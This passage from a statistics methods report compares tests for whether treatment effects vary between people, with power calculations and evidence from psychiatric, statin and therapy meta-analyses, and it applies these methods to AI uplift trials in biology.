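Lu and Song use expectiles, which are like quantiles but depend on how far scores lie from a point as well as how many lie on each side. At the 0.8 expectile, 0.8 times the total distance of the scores above it equals 0.2 times the total distance of the scores below it. The 0.5 expectile is the mean. Under a pure shift, the gap between the arms is the same at every expectile.

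In the earlier example, where four volunteers gain 3 points and the fifth gains 48, the 0.8 expectile is 46.4 for the unaided scores and 64.0 for the AI scores, a gap of 17.6 points. The gap is 12 points at the mean and 7.1 at the 0.2 expectile. The test subtracts the gap at the mean from the gap at each expectile and uses either the largest difference or the average squared difference as its statistic. Researchers can also divide each difference by its standard error, so that noisy parts of the distribution count for less.

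To get a p-value, the test calculates once how much each participant's score contributes to the error in the curve, including the error from estimating the average effect. It then multiplies these contributions by random weights that average zero and adds them up, repeating this hundreds of times with new random weights to estimate how large the statistic would be by chance. Researchers don't have to estimate a density or choose how much to smooth the data. The scores must have a finite variance and no large clusters at a single value near the expectiles in use, so the test may not suit a trial in which many people score 0. The p-value is approximate and depends on a large sample for its accuracy.

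Lu and Song compared their test with several others in 1,000 simulated trials for each setting. The table gives the percentage of their smallest trials, with fifty people in each arm, in which each test rejected a constant effect at the 5% level. The results for the expectile test use the average squared departure after division by the standard errors.

| Scores | Treated arm's SD | Expectile | Randomization | Subsampling | Martingale and reshuffling, cumulative | Martingale and reshuffling, quantile |
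|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Same | 6.3 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| | 50% larger | 78.7 | 21.9 | 53.5 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| t | Same | 5.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| | 50% larger | 58.7 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 37.5 |
| Log-normal | Same | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| | 50% larger | 23.0 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 56.0 | 56.8 |

The expectile test performs very well when scores are normally distributed. The F test, the best available test in that case, would reject in about 80% of the trials with unequal SDs. The randomization test rejects in only 22%, partly because it is conservative and partly because the shifted KS statistic is not very sensitive to a difference in spread. Using a variance ratio in the randomization test would probably recover much of the lost power while keeping its protection against false rejections.

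With log-normal scores, the two tests that combine the martingale transformation with reshuffling seem the most powerful, but they also reject a true constant effect in about 20% of trials, so a rejection from either would be hard to trust. The expectile test's advantage over the randomization test is much smaller here, at 23% against 17%. None of the tests is much use for detecting a subtle difference in shape at this sample size. When the SDs were equal but the treated arm's scores followed a t distribution instead of a normal distribution, no test rejected in more than 11% of trials.

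The expectile test's developers ran these simulations, which mostly involve changes in spread, and such changes suit the test. Some versions of the test also reject a true constant effect too often in the smallest trials. The version that uses the largest departure rejected it in 8.8% of the log-normal trials. The problem may well be worse with twenty people per arm, so in a trial of that size the expectile test is better used alongside the randomization test than in place of it.

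### Average effects that differ by characteristics

Some tests with similar names address a different hypothesis. In *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Yu (2026) tests whether the average effect is the same for people with different measured characteristics. Suppose that among both experienced and inexperienced volunteers, half gain 4 points from the treatment and half gain 20. The average effect is 12 points in both groups, even though individual effects vary. Yu acknowledges this possibility and aims to detect only the variation that measured characteristics explain. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016) call the explained part systematic variation, and their test for it also allows for people who don't take up the treatment.

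Yu's test first predicts each person's score with and without the treatment from their characteristics. It then takes the difference between the two predictions and corrects it using the person's actual score. In a trial with equal chances of assignment, the test adds 10 points to the difference if someone in the AI arm scores 5 points more than predicted, and subtracts 10 if someone in the control arm does. The corrected differences are very noisy for individuals but have the right average for each kind of person. The test then checks whether characteristics predict them more accurately than the overall average does. If so, the average effect differs between kinds of people.

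When the average effect is the same for everyone, both ways of predicting have the same true error, and if both errors are calculated on the same people, there is almost no chance variation to judge their difference against. Yu therefore calculates each error on a different half of a held-out group. In simulations with 250 people and 50 characteristics, this test wrongly found variation in the average effect about 4% of the time, compared with 20% and 99% for two older tests. Its power ranged from 34% to 95%, depending on the pattern of effects and the prediction method. The lower figures are discouraging for uplift trials, because most have fewer than 250 people and the simulated effects varied by more than the random noise in the scores. In a small trial, it makes more sense to choose one or two characteristics in advance and test whether the effect differs by them.

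Such a test can also detect variation that comparing the arms' scores cannot. In the earlier population where effects varied but the arms' score distributions differed only by a shift, people who would score 30 without the AI gain 16 points on average, while those who would score 50 gain 8. A pre-test that predicts unaided scores could reveal this difference.

In the table below, a test is exact if it rejects the hypothesis of a constant effect, when that hypothesis is true, with probability no greater than the significance level, however small the trial.

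| Test | What it detects | What it assumes | Exact in small samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F test | Unequal variances | Bell-curve scores | Yes, if scores follow a bell curve |
| Log SD ratio | Unequal SDs | Bell-curve scores | No |
| Kurtosis-corrected ratio | Unequal variances | Finite kurtosis | No |
| Levene (mean), Glejser | Unequal average distances from the mean | Roughly symmetric scores | No |
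| Brown–Forsythe | Unequal average distances from the median | Little about shape | No |
| Randomization test | Differences in spread or shape, depending on the statistic | Known assignment rule | Yes, with an exact interval for the average effect |
| Subsampling | Unequal gaps between quantiles | Continuous scores, subsamples that are a small share of the trial | No |
| Martingale transformation, with or without reshuffling | Differences in spread or shape | Continuous scores with a smooth density | Only in special cases, with reshuffling |
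| Characteristic function of differences | Differences in spread or shape, except mirror images | Random sample of people | No |
| Expectile | Differences in spread or shape | Finite variance, no large clusters of equal scores | No |
| Yu's test | Average effects that differ by measured characteristics | Accurate predictions from characteristics | No |

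## Power in trials the size of uplift studies

The power of a test is how often it rejects the hypothesis of a constant effect when effects vary. Power depends heavily on the number of participants. Two studies from 2026 show how many people uplift researchers manage to recruit.

### Two biology studies from 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm achieved.

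The researchers chose this size to detect an average effect. They expected the AI to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and about 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that increase. Because so few people in either arm finished, the trial had less power than planned even for the average effect.

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers and had two separate groups. In one, ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered biology questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI from one question to the next. In the other, 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds took on long coding tasks. Each typically did one task in one condition, so only 15 people attempted any given task.

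### Which outcomes have a spread to compare

Hong and colleagues' main outcome was pass/fail, so its variance gives no information beyond the success rates. They also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. Adding up the steps each person completed would give a progress score from 0 to 22. A variance comparison could use this score, but the result would be hard to interpret because the steps are not equal units. One step is reporting that you have started, and another is producing two error-free DNA constructs. The cell culture task also has a ceiling, since 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm reached its last step.

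An SD of times to success would leave out the 45% of the control arm who never succeeded at cell culture. Researchers could still compare the faster part of each distribution. The number of attempts before success also leaves out everyone who never succeeded.

The best candidate is probably a measurement that the researchers converted to pass or fail. In the first task, participants used a pipette to prepare a series of dye samples, and a machine measured how far each sample was from the correct concentration. The percentage error on the first submission is a continuous outcome that nearly every participant should have. Later submissions are less suitable because participants who had already passed had no reason to submit again.

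In Zhang and colleagues' study, the long virology task was scored from 0 to 1, and the mean was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. These means are far enough from the ends of the scale for a comparison of spread to make sense. But with 15 participants, each arm had only seven or eight people, so by the calculation below, one arm's SD would have to be about three times the other's for a good chance of detecting the difference. An SD on this scale cannot exceed about 0.5, so the less variable arm would need an SD below about 0.17.

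### The smallest difference a trial can detect

If scores follow a bell curve, the variance of a sample of n people has a standard error of √[2/(n − 1)] times the true variance. For small errors, a proportional error in the variance is about the same as an error in its logarithm. The log of the SD is half the log of the variance, so its standard error is half as large, or √[1/(2(n − 1))]. The two arms contain different people, so their squared errors add:

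SE(log SD ratio) = √[1/(2(n₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(n₀ − 1))].

With n people in each arm, this simplifies to 1/√(n − 1).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed log SD ratio is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true log ratio were exactly that far from zero, the test would have about 50% power. For 80% power, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. With 75 people per arm, the standard error is 0.116, so the smallest SD ratio detectable with 80% power is e^(2.80 × 0.116), or 1.39.

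The table shows what trials of different sizes can detect with 80% power. It gives all effects in control SDs.

| People per arm | Average effect | SD ratio | SD of effects unrelated to unaided scores | SD of effects that rise in step with unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.54 | 2.3 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.49 | 1.1 | 0.49 |
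| 75 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

(The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest trials. An exact calculation for ten people per arm gives an SD ratio of about 2.7.)

The two columns on the right show the SD of the effects implied by each SD ratio under two assumptions. If effects are unrelated to unaided scores, the variance identity gives an SD of √(ratio² − 1) control SDs. If the best unaided performers gain most, in exact proportion to their lead, the SD is the ratio minus 1. A trial can therefore detect much smaller variation in effects when the AI amplifies existing skill than when its benefits are unrelated to skill. If the AI narrows the spread of scores, the detectable ratio is the reciprocal. With 75 people per arm this is 0.72, which would mean that the AI removes 28% of everyone's distance from the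 mean.

Researchers often plan trials to detect an average effect of half an SD, which takes 64 people per arm. In a trial of that size, the variance comparison would have the same power as the test of the average only if individual effects had an SD of about 1.0, assuming they are unrelated to unaided scores. If those effects followed a bell curve around the half-SD average, the AI would lower the scores of 31% of people. Detecting effects with an SD of 0.5 would take about 630 people per arm.

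Comparing variances is at an even greater disadvantage if the variation comes from a characteristic that researchers could have measured. Suppose half the volunteers are good at questioning a chatbot and gain half an SD more than the rest. If a short test before the trial identified them, researchers could compare the average effect in the two groups. This would need about 256 people per arm, by the fourfold rule that Mills and colleagues give for subgroup differences. Across all volunteers, the effects have an SD of only 0.25, which raises the AI arm's SD by 3%. A variance comparison doesn't require researchers to name the characteristic, but it would need about 8,500 people per arm to detect that increase, more than 30 times as many.

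### Heavy tails

The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve. With other distributions, the standard error of the log SD ratio depends on the kurtosis, κ. Under Ding and colleagues' correction, a trial needs (κ − 1)/2 times as many people as it would with a bell curve.

Exponential waiting times have a kurtosis κ of 9, so a trial needs four times as many people as it would with normally distributed scores. With 200 people per arm, the smallest detectable SD ratio is about 1.5, the same as for normally distributed scores with 50 per arm. With 75 per arm, it rises from 1.39 to about 1.9. The t distribution in the earlier simulations also has a kurtosis of 9, but it is symmetric and looks so much like a normal distribution that researchers could easily miss the difference in a sample of 75.

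For log-normal scores the factor is about 57, so comparing variances on the original scale is impractical. Taking logarithms makes these scores normally distributed and removes the penalty. This is a good reason to plan to analyze completion times on a log scale if the hypothesis is a constant percentage saving.

Tails can also be lighter than a bell curve's. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the factor is 0.4, and 75 people per arm could detect a ratio of about 1.23. Researchers would need the kurtosis correction or a randomization test to gain this sensitivity, because the ordinary F test doesn't adjust for lighter tails.

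### The power of the randomization test

Ding and colleagues measured the power of their test in simulated trials in which people with higher untreated outcomes gained more. Treated outcomes had the same distribution shape as untreated ones, but an SD 1.2 or 1.5 times as large. They used the shifted KS statistic and took the largest p-value in a 99.9% interval. The table gives the percentage of trials in which their test rejected a constant effect, alongside the F test's approximate power from the formula above.

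| Participants in total | SD ratio | Randomization test, bell curve | F test, bell curve | Randomization test, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 25 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 81 | 19.3 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 24.8 | 73 | 19.8 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 52.3 | 95 | 35.1 |
| 800 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100 | 94.1 |

With 100 participants and an SD ratio of 1.2, the randomization test rejects the null hypothesis in 5.5% of trials, which is only slightly better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

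The randomization test is conservative, but this explains only about 10 of the 58 percentage points between the two tests' power. In simulated trials with 100 participants and normally distributed scores, it rejected a true constant effect only 2.3% of the time. An F test with the same 2.3% false positive rate would still detect an SD ratio of 1.5 about 71% of the time. The choice of statistic explains most of the remaining gap.

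The shifted KS statistic does poorly here because increasing a normal distribution's SD by half creates only a small gap between the aligned cumulative curves. The gap is widest about 1.2 control SDs above the mean, where 89% of the control distribution and 79% of the treated distribution lie below that point. With 50 people in each arm, 10 percentage points is five people, and chance often produces a gap that large.

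Using a variance ratio in the randomization test avoids most of this loss when scores are roughly bell-shaped. The method is conservative, which still reduces power slightly, so the detectable ratios in the earlier table are a best case. For very skewed scores, the shifted KS statistic is better. With 400 participants, log-normal scores and an SD ratio of 1.5, the kurtosis formula gives a variance comparison a power of only about 12%, while the shifted KS statistic reached 70.5%. The formula is rough for such extreme scores, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Subsampling also had low power, at 32.9%.

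### What a baseline measure can save

Adjusting for a good baseline measure removes some of the variance in outcomes, so variation in treatment effects makes up a larger share of what remains. This can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs to detect that variation.

Suppose the effects have an SD of 0.5 control SDs, so their variance is 0.25 times the control variance. If a baseline measure explains half the variance in unaided scores, adjusting for it reduces the control arm's variance from 1 to 0.5. The AI arm's variance falls from 1.25 to 0.75, provided the effects are unrelated to the part of the unaided scores that the measure doesn't explain. The variance ratio then rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and the SD ratio rises from 1.12 to 1.22.

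| Share of variance in unaided scores explained | SD ratio after adjustment | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 630 |
| 25% | 1.15 | 380 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 190 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 66 |

A baseline measure that explains half the outcome variance would roughly halve the number of people needed to detect an average effect, but would cut the number needed to detect varying effects by 70%. This calculation ignores the error from estimating the regression, which matters when the control arm is small.

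Explaining half the variance requires a correlation of 0.71 between the baseline measure and the final score, which is hard to achieve. Hong and colleagues asked participants about their experience in biology and gave them a test of nonverbal reasoning. Biology experience didn't predict success at cell culture at all, perhaps because everyone in the trial was a novice. People who scored one SD higher on the reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of success, which corresponds to explaining about 11% of the variation in people's tendency to succeed, measured on the logistic regression scale. Adjusting for a measure that weak would only reduce the number of people needed per arm from 630 to about 510. Participants also took the reasoning test at the end of the study, but an adjustment should use measures taken before the study starts.

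The most promising baseline measure is a shorter version of the task, which every participant does without AI before random assignment. This takes more of each participant's time, but that is often easier to get than additional participants.

### Several tasks per person

Researchers can also ask each person to do several tasks in their assigned condition and compare the spread of people's average scores, which reduces the variance due to luck. In the earlier example, skill had an SD of 12 points and luck an SD of 9, so control scores had an SD of 15. Suppose the AI's effect has an SD of 7.5 points and each person gains the same amount on every task. A trial with one task per person needs about 630 people in each arm. With four tasks per person, the variance due to luck falls from 81 to about 20, and the trial needs about 360 people in each arm. Adding more tasks can't reduce this below about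 290, because the differences in skill remain. If the AI helps the same person with one task and not with another, averaging also removes some of the variation in its effect from the scores.

The saving does not come from the larger number of scores. Suppose 25 people in each arm do four tasks each, and an analyst treats the results as 100 independent scores per arm. A skilled person's four scores all tend to be high, so they give less information about the spread of scores than four different people's would. If two scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.64, the 100 scores give about as much information about the spread as 45 independent ones. The analyst's test would then reject a true constant effect about 19% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid this, researchers can average each person's scores, or keep each person's scores together when they reassign people in a randomization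 test.

Hong and colleagues found strong signs of this kind of dependence. They compared several statistical models of five results from each of 153 participants. Models that gave each participant their own skill level predicted left-out results far better than models that treated the five results as independent. Skill may not explain all of the dependence. Participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce a virus, and 25 left early or missed too many sessions, which could have hurt their results on several tasks.

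The ten people who answered questions in Zhang and colleagues' study each worked both with and without AI, so a gain can be estimated for each person, unlike in an ordinary trial. Judging by the number of questions in the study, each person answered about 39, or roughly 20 in each condition. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. At those rates, the standard error of one person's estimated gain is about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 12, so apparent differences between the ten people could easily be luck. Asking more questions would not show how much effects vary in a wider population, because only ten people took part. The randomization test doesn't fit this design either, because participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one.

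### What a non-rejection leaves open

When a test doesn't reject a constant effect, researchers should report a confidence interval for the SD ratio, since the p-value alone doesn't show how much variation the trial could have missed. If scores follow a bell curve, exactly equal observed SDs in the two arms are the result that looks most like a constant effect.

| People per arm | 95% interval for the SD ratio | Largest SD of unrelated effects in the interval |
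|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 to 1.92 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.67 to 1.49 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 75 | 0.80 to 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.57 |

The last column, in control SDs, assumes that effects are unrelated to unaided scores. If people who score well unaided tend to gain less, the effects could vary more than the column shows.

Suppose a trial with 75 people per arm, about the size of Hong and colleagues', found an average gain of 12 points and an outcome SD of 10 points in both arms. The data would be consistent with everyone gaining exactly 12 points, but also with individual effects that have an SD of 7.6 points. In that case, about 6 people in 100 would do worse with the AI and another 6 would gain more than 24 points.

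The uncertainty matters most at the top of the scale. In the earlier example, a plan had to score 80 to work in a laboratory, and the AI arm's mean was 52. If the AI arm's true SD is 10, about 3 people in 1,000 reach 80. If it is 12.6, the upper end of the interval, about 13 in 1,000 do. If it is 8, the lower end, hardly anyone does. So even when the SDs in a trial of 150 people match perfectly, we can't estimate to within a factor of four how many people the AI would bring to that level.

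Intervals from real trials are just as wide. In the trial of online psychotherapy that Mills and colleagues analysed, 113 treated and 97 control patients completed the follow-up. The variance ratio was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.0, so the SD of the treated patients' scores could have been anywhere from 31% smaller than the control patients' to equal to it. Even this interval assumes that the scores were normally distributed, which they were not.

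Researchers who want to claim that effects vary little should decide before the trial which SD ratio would be large enough to matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. A ratio of 1.12 corresponds to effects that have an SD of half a control SD and are unrelated to untreated outcomes. To exclude that ratio, a trial would need about 310 people per arm even if the observed SDs were identical. The observed SDs will usually differ a little by chance, so a trial designed for this purpose would need more people than that.

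## What variance comparisons have found in medicine, education and AI assistance

A single trial of ordinary size can easily miss a difference in spread, so medical researchers have combined several trials for each of psychotherapy, statins and psychiatric drugs. Most of the combined ratios are a little below 1. The psychiatric results have led researchers to argue about what a ratio near 1 means for individual patients.

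### Pooling ratios across trials

To pool trials, researchers calculate each trial's log SD ratio and its standard error. They then average the log ratios, weighting each by one over its squared standard error so that more precise trials count for more. Suppose one trial has 20 people per arm and an SD ratio of 1.5, and another has 100 per arm and a ratio of 1.1. The weights are 19 and 99, and the pooled ratio is 1.16, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.38.

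This calculation assumes that both trials have the same true ratio. A random-effects analysis instead estimates the variance of the true ratios between trials and adds it to each trial's sampling variance, which widens the interval and makes the weights more equal. Researchers usually also report I², the share of the variation between the trials' results that chance doesn't explain.

Pooling trials can make up for the low power of single trials. A trial with 25 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting an SD ratio of 1.77. Pooling twenty such trials with the same true ratio gives the same chance of detecting a ratio of about 1.14, roughly matching one trial with 500 people per arm. But if the treatment raised the SD by a fifth in ten trials and lowered it by a sixth in the other ten, the pooled ratio would be 1, and adding more such trials would make that misleading figure more precise.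 The pooled trials therefore need to test the same treatment and measure the same kind of outcome.

Mills and colleagues recommend pooling estimates instead of p-values, because a combined p-value above 0.05 doesn't show whether the difference is small or the evidence is weak. They say researchers can pool differences in variance if every trial used the same scale, but should pool ratios if the scales differ. Both methods require correct SDs. If someone enters one arm's standard error as its SD in a trial with 25 people per arm, the SD ratio is wrong by a factor of five.

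### Online therapy and statins

Mills and colleagues analysed a single trial, which compared usual care plus online cognitive behavioural therapy with usual care on a waiting list. After four months, the treated patients averaged 14.5 on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, with an SD of 11.2. The control patients averaged 22.0, with an SD of 13.5. These SDs give the variance ratio of 0.69 reported earlier.

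Lower scores mean less depression, so a narrower spread suggests that therapy lowered scores most among patients who would otherwise have stayed most depressed. The original trial had found a larger benefit for patients who were more severely depressed at the start. Adjusting for initial severity, which weakened the Glejser result, also shrank the estimated difference between the variances from −62 to −21. The adjusted estimate is very uncertain. Its published interval, −191 to −2.3, excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with its p-value of 0.36.

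The treated arm also varied slightly less before treatment, with an SD of 8.3 against 9.3. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17), but it is in the same direction as the later difference and may have contributed to it.

Mills and colleagues then pooled 11 trials of computer-based therapy, each with 44 to 216 participants, that used versions of the same questionnaire. The pooled variance ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00. Most individual trials also had a narrower spread in the treated arm, and the true differences showed little sign of varying between trials (I² = 20%). So the narrowing is probably not specific to one trial. It may still be partly due to the questionnaire's floor at zero, which pooling can't remove because the trials share it.

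The statin analysis covered 22 trials in people with chronic kidney disease. Statins lowered LDL cholesterol by 44 mg/dL on average, and the pooled variance ratio was 0.66, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.91. Single trials can be erratic. One had a ratio of 9.5, with an interval from 1.9 to 47.5.

If statins lowered cholesterol by the same percentage in every patient, the coefficient of variation would not change. It was 0.03 higher in the treated arms, with an interval from about 0 to 0.06, because the spread narrowed proportionally less than the mean fell. Mills and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that statins work better for some people for reasons other than their initial cholesterol. The evidence is weak because the interval reaches zero and results varied considerably between trials (I² was 68%). The lower variance in the treated arms is firmer evidence that the effect in mg/dL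 differs between patients, but a uniform percentage cut would be enough to cause such differences.

### A survey of 208 trials

Cortés and colleagues studied how often treatments change the spread of outcomes. They searched for trials published in 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2013 and found 542 of the right design, but only 208 reported enough to compare SDs at the start and end of the trial.

The variances differed significantly in 40 of the 208 trials (19%), where chance would produce about ten. After adjustment for baseline differences, the average variance ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.81 to 0.97). At one extreme, in a trial of blood fats after a meal, the treated arm's variance was 24 times the control arm's. At the other, in a trial that measured symptoms of post-traumatic stress, the SDs were 3 in the treated arm and 16 in the control arm.

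The 19% figure could overstate or understate the share of treatments with varying effects. The survey's standard errors assume normally distributed outcomes, so skewed outcomes would produce too many significant differences, while low power would hide many real ones. The average ratio is even harder to interpret because it combines unrelated treatments and outcomes. In 68% of the trials a lower score meant improvement, so some of the narrowing may have occurred because SDs often fall along with means. Reviewers also disagreed about the paper. The journal publishes their verdicts, and Mills and colleagues' reference list gives two approvals, one approval with reservations and three refusals.

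### Antipsychotics and antidepressants

In *Evaluation of Differences in Individual Treatment Response in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief among psychiatrists that some patients respond well to a drug while others hardly respond. They used 52 placebo-controlled trials of antipsychotics with 15,360 patients, and reasoned that if patients responded differently to the drug itself, outcomes should vary more on the drug than on placebo. Outcomes varied slightly less on the drug, with a pooled drug-to-placebo variability ratio of 0.97 (interval 0.95 to 0.99). They concluded that the average effect is a reasonable assumption for the individual patient, though they could not rule out subsets of patients who respond differently.

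Their result doesn't quite support that conclusion. A constant effect would give a ratio of 1, and the interval excludes 1. By the variance identity, a smaller spread in the treated arm also means that effects vary, unless something like dropout or the limits of the scale caused the difference. The least variation that could produce this ratio is tiny, at 3% of the placebo group's SD. Still, a ratio below 1 is not evidence for a constant effect, even though the researchers had expected varying effects to push it above 1.

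Plöderl and Hengartner (2019), in *What are the chances for personalised treatment with antidepressants?*, asked the same question about depression. They reasoned that personalised treatment makes sense only if the effect differs between patients. They compared variances in 169 trials and found no evidence of such differences. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, used 222 trials covering 19 drugs and 61,144 patients. Their ratio was 0.98 for symptom scores at the end of treatment and 1.00 for the change in scores from the start. No single drug differed from placebo in the spread of outcomes. They call the measure a ratio of variances in their abstract, but their formula divides SDs.

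The table gives all the pooled results as SD ratios. The last column gives the smallest SD of individual effects consistent with each ratio, in units of the control arm's SD.

| Treatment and outcome | Source | Trials | SD ratio (95% interval) | Smallest SD of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based therapy, depression score | Mills and colleagues | 11 | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.09 |
| Statins, LDL cholesterol | Mills and colleagues | 22 | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.95) | 0.19 |
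| Antipsychotics, change in symptoms | Winkelbeiner and colleagues | 52 | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.03 |
| Antidepressants, final symptoms | Munkholm and colleagues | 222 in both rows | 0.98 (0.96 to 1.00) | 0.02 |
| Antidepressants, change in symptoms | Munkholm and colleagues | 222 in both rows | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02) | 0 |

Plöderl and Hengartner, Volkmann and colleagues, and Munkholm and colleagues all took their trials from the same collection of 522. The agreement between their results therefore mainly shows that the choice of method made little difference, although Munkholm and colleagues see their agreement with earlier results as a sign of robustness.

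Even with this many patients, the upper limit of 1.02 is compatible with some variation in drug effects. Munkholm and colleagues use an SD of 8 points for final depression scores in their simulations. If drug effects were unrelated to how patients would have done on placebo, a ratio of 1.02 would mean the effects had an SD of 1.6 points. That is small on a scale that runs to 52, but the average benefit is only about 2 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one patient in ten would do worse on the drug than on placebo, and about one in ten would gain more than 4 points.

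### The argument over the missing correlation

The main published objection is that effects can vary substantially even when the ratio is near 1, if patients who do well on placebo tend to gain less from the drug. In *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022) consider such a negative correlation more likely, because a patient who improves a lot on placebo has less room to improve further. They tried to estimate the correlation and use it to calculate how much the effects vary.

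Let r be the SD ratio, ρ the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient, and s the SD of the effects in placebo SDs. The variance identity becomes

r² = 1 + s² + 2ρs,

and solving it for s gives

s = −ρ ± √(r² − 1 + ρ²).

McCutcheon and colleagues use the solution with the plus sign. Their most cautious estimate of ρ was −0.32. Across 66 trials with 17,202 patients, they calculated that drug effects have an average benefit of 8.6 points on a standard scale of schizophrenia symptoms, with an SD of 13.5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of patients improve by at least 17.7 points more than they would have on placebo, and another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would have on placebo. These proportions follow from the average, the SD and the assumed shape, and no one observed these patients being harmed.

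The objection is correct, and it applies the earlier equal-variance counterexample to real drugs. The estimate of 13.5 points is much less secure, partly because it depends on which of two solutions is chosen. With a ratio of 0.97 and a correlation of −0.32, the equation has two positive solutions, 0.53 and 0.11. If improvement on placebo had an SD of 20 points, the SD of the effects could be about 11 points or about 2, and the ratio and correlation alone don't determine which.

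The estimates of the correlation have problems too. McCutcheon and colleagues obtained three:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Follow patients from placebo to open treatment with the drug | −0.62 |
| Predict each patient's effect from age, sex and initial severity | −0.32 |
| Compare average placebo response and average drug effect across trials | −0.39 |

In the first estimate, a patient's response to placebo was the improvement during the placebo period, and the drug's effect was the further improvement after the switch. Both figures are calculated from the score at the end of the placebo period, but with opposite signs, so a patient who happens to have a good day at that assessment seems to respond well to placebo and then poorly to the drug. If neither placebo nor drug did anything, and symptoms just fluctuated by the same amount around a fixed level at each of the three assessments,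 the correlation between the two would still be −0.5.

Comparisons across trials have a milder version of this flaw. If the placebo patients in one trial happen to improve more than usual, that trial's placebo response rises and its estimated drug effect falls. McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across trials need not hold across patients. At least two of their methods are biased towards a negative result, although they see no reason why any of them would be.

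The estimate of −0.32, which they used to calculate the 13.5 points, comes from a regression on one trial with 384 patients on a drug and 88 on placebo. It reflects only the part of the effect that age, sex and initial severity predict, but the formula requires the correlation with the whole effect, which could be weaker or stronger.

Howes and Chapman describe the paper as a correction of an earlier analysis of the same 17,202 patients, which had found that outcomes varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo. Howes also co-wrote the 2022 paper. They write that the new analysis found higher variability of treatment response in patients on the drug. This could mislead readers, because the outcomes in the two arms had not changed. The new figure is the calculated spread of individual effects, which is large because of the correlation put into the formula.

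Munkholm and colleagues had already conceded that equal variances do not exclude varying effects. They argue that a constant effect is still the simplest explanation, because if effects varied, the covariance would have to equal exactly minus half their variance, which they consider unlikely. This is a fair argument against large, stable differences between patients, which would have to balance closely for every drug. It is weak against variation from fluctuating symptoms, which can leave the variances equal without any coincidence, as luck did in the uplift example. Munkholm and colleagues themselves think a patient's response to treatment probably differs from one occasion to the next.

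So the SD ratios make it less plausible that antidepressants help some patients greatly and do nothing for the rest, but they can't show that everyone gains 2 points. Better evidence would come from trials that switch each patient between drug and placebo several times. Munkholm and colleagues explain that these are hard to run in depression because the drugs take weeks to work, their effects may carry over into the next period, and stopping them can cause withdrawal symptoms.

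### Education and AI assistance

In education, the Head Start analysis rejected a constant effect by comparing whole distributions, so it doesn't give an SD ratio to compare with the medical ones. The two biology studies from 2026 don't give a useful one either.

In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the completion rates for the core tasks imply SDs of 0.22 in the AI arm and 0.25 in the control arm. The SD ratio is 0.90, with an approximate interval from 0.49 to 1.63. For reaching the last step of cell culture, the ratio is 0.93, with an interval from about 0.85 to 1.02. The SD of a pass/fail outcome only restates the success rate, so pooled analyses of SD ratios should exclude such outcomes, even when the interval is narrow for a trial of 153 people, as the second one is.

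Zhang and colleagues' long virology task did have a graded score, but only seven or eight people per arm. Even if the two SDs were equal and scores followed a bell curve, the interval for their ratio would run from about 0.42 to 2.26.

The medical results are a poor guide to uplift trials because therapy and statins lower scores towards a floor at zero. An AI that helps people raises scores away from a floor, so the SD ratio could be above 1 on a hard task.

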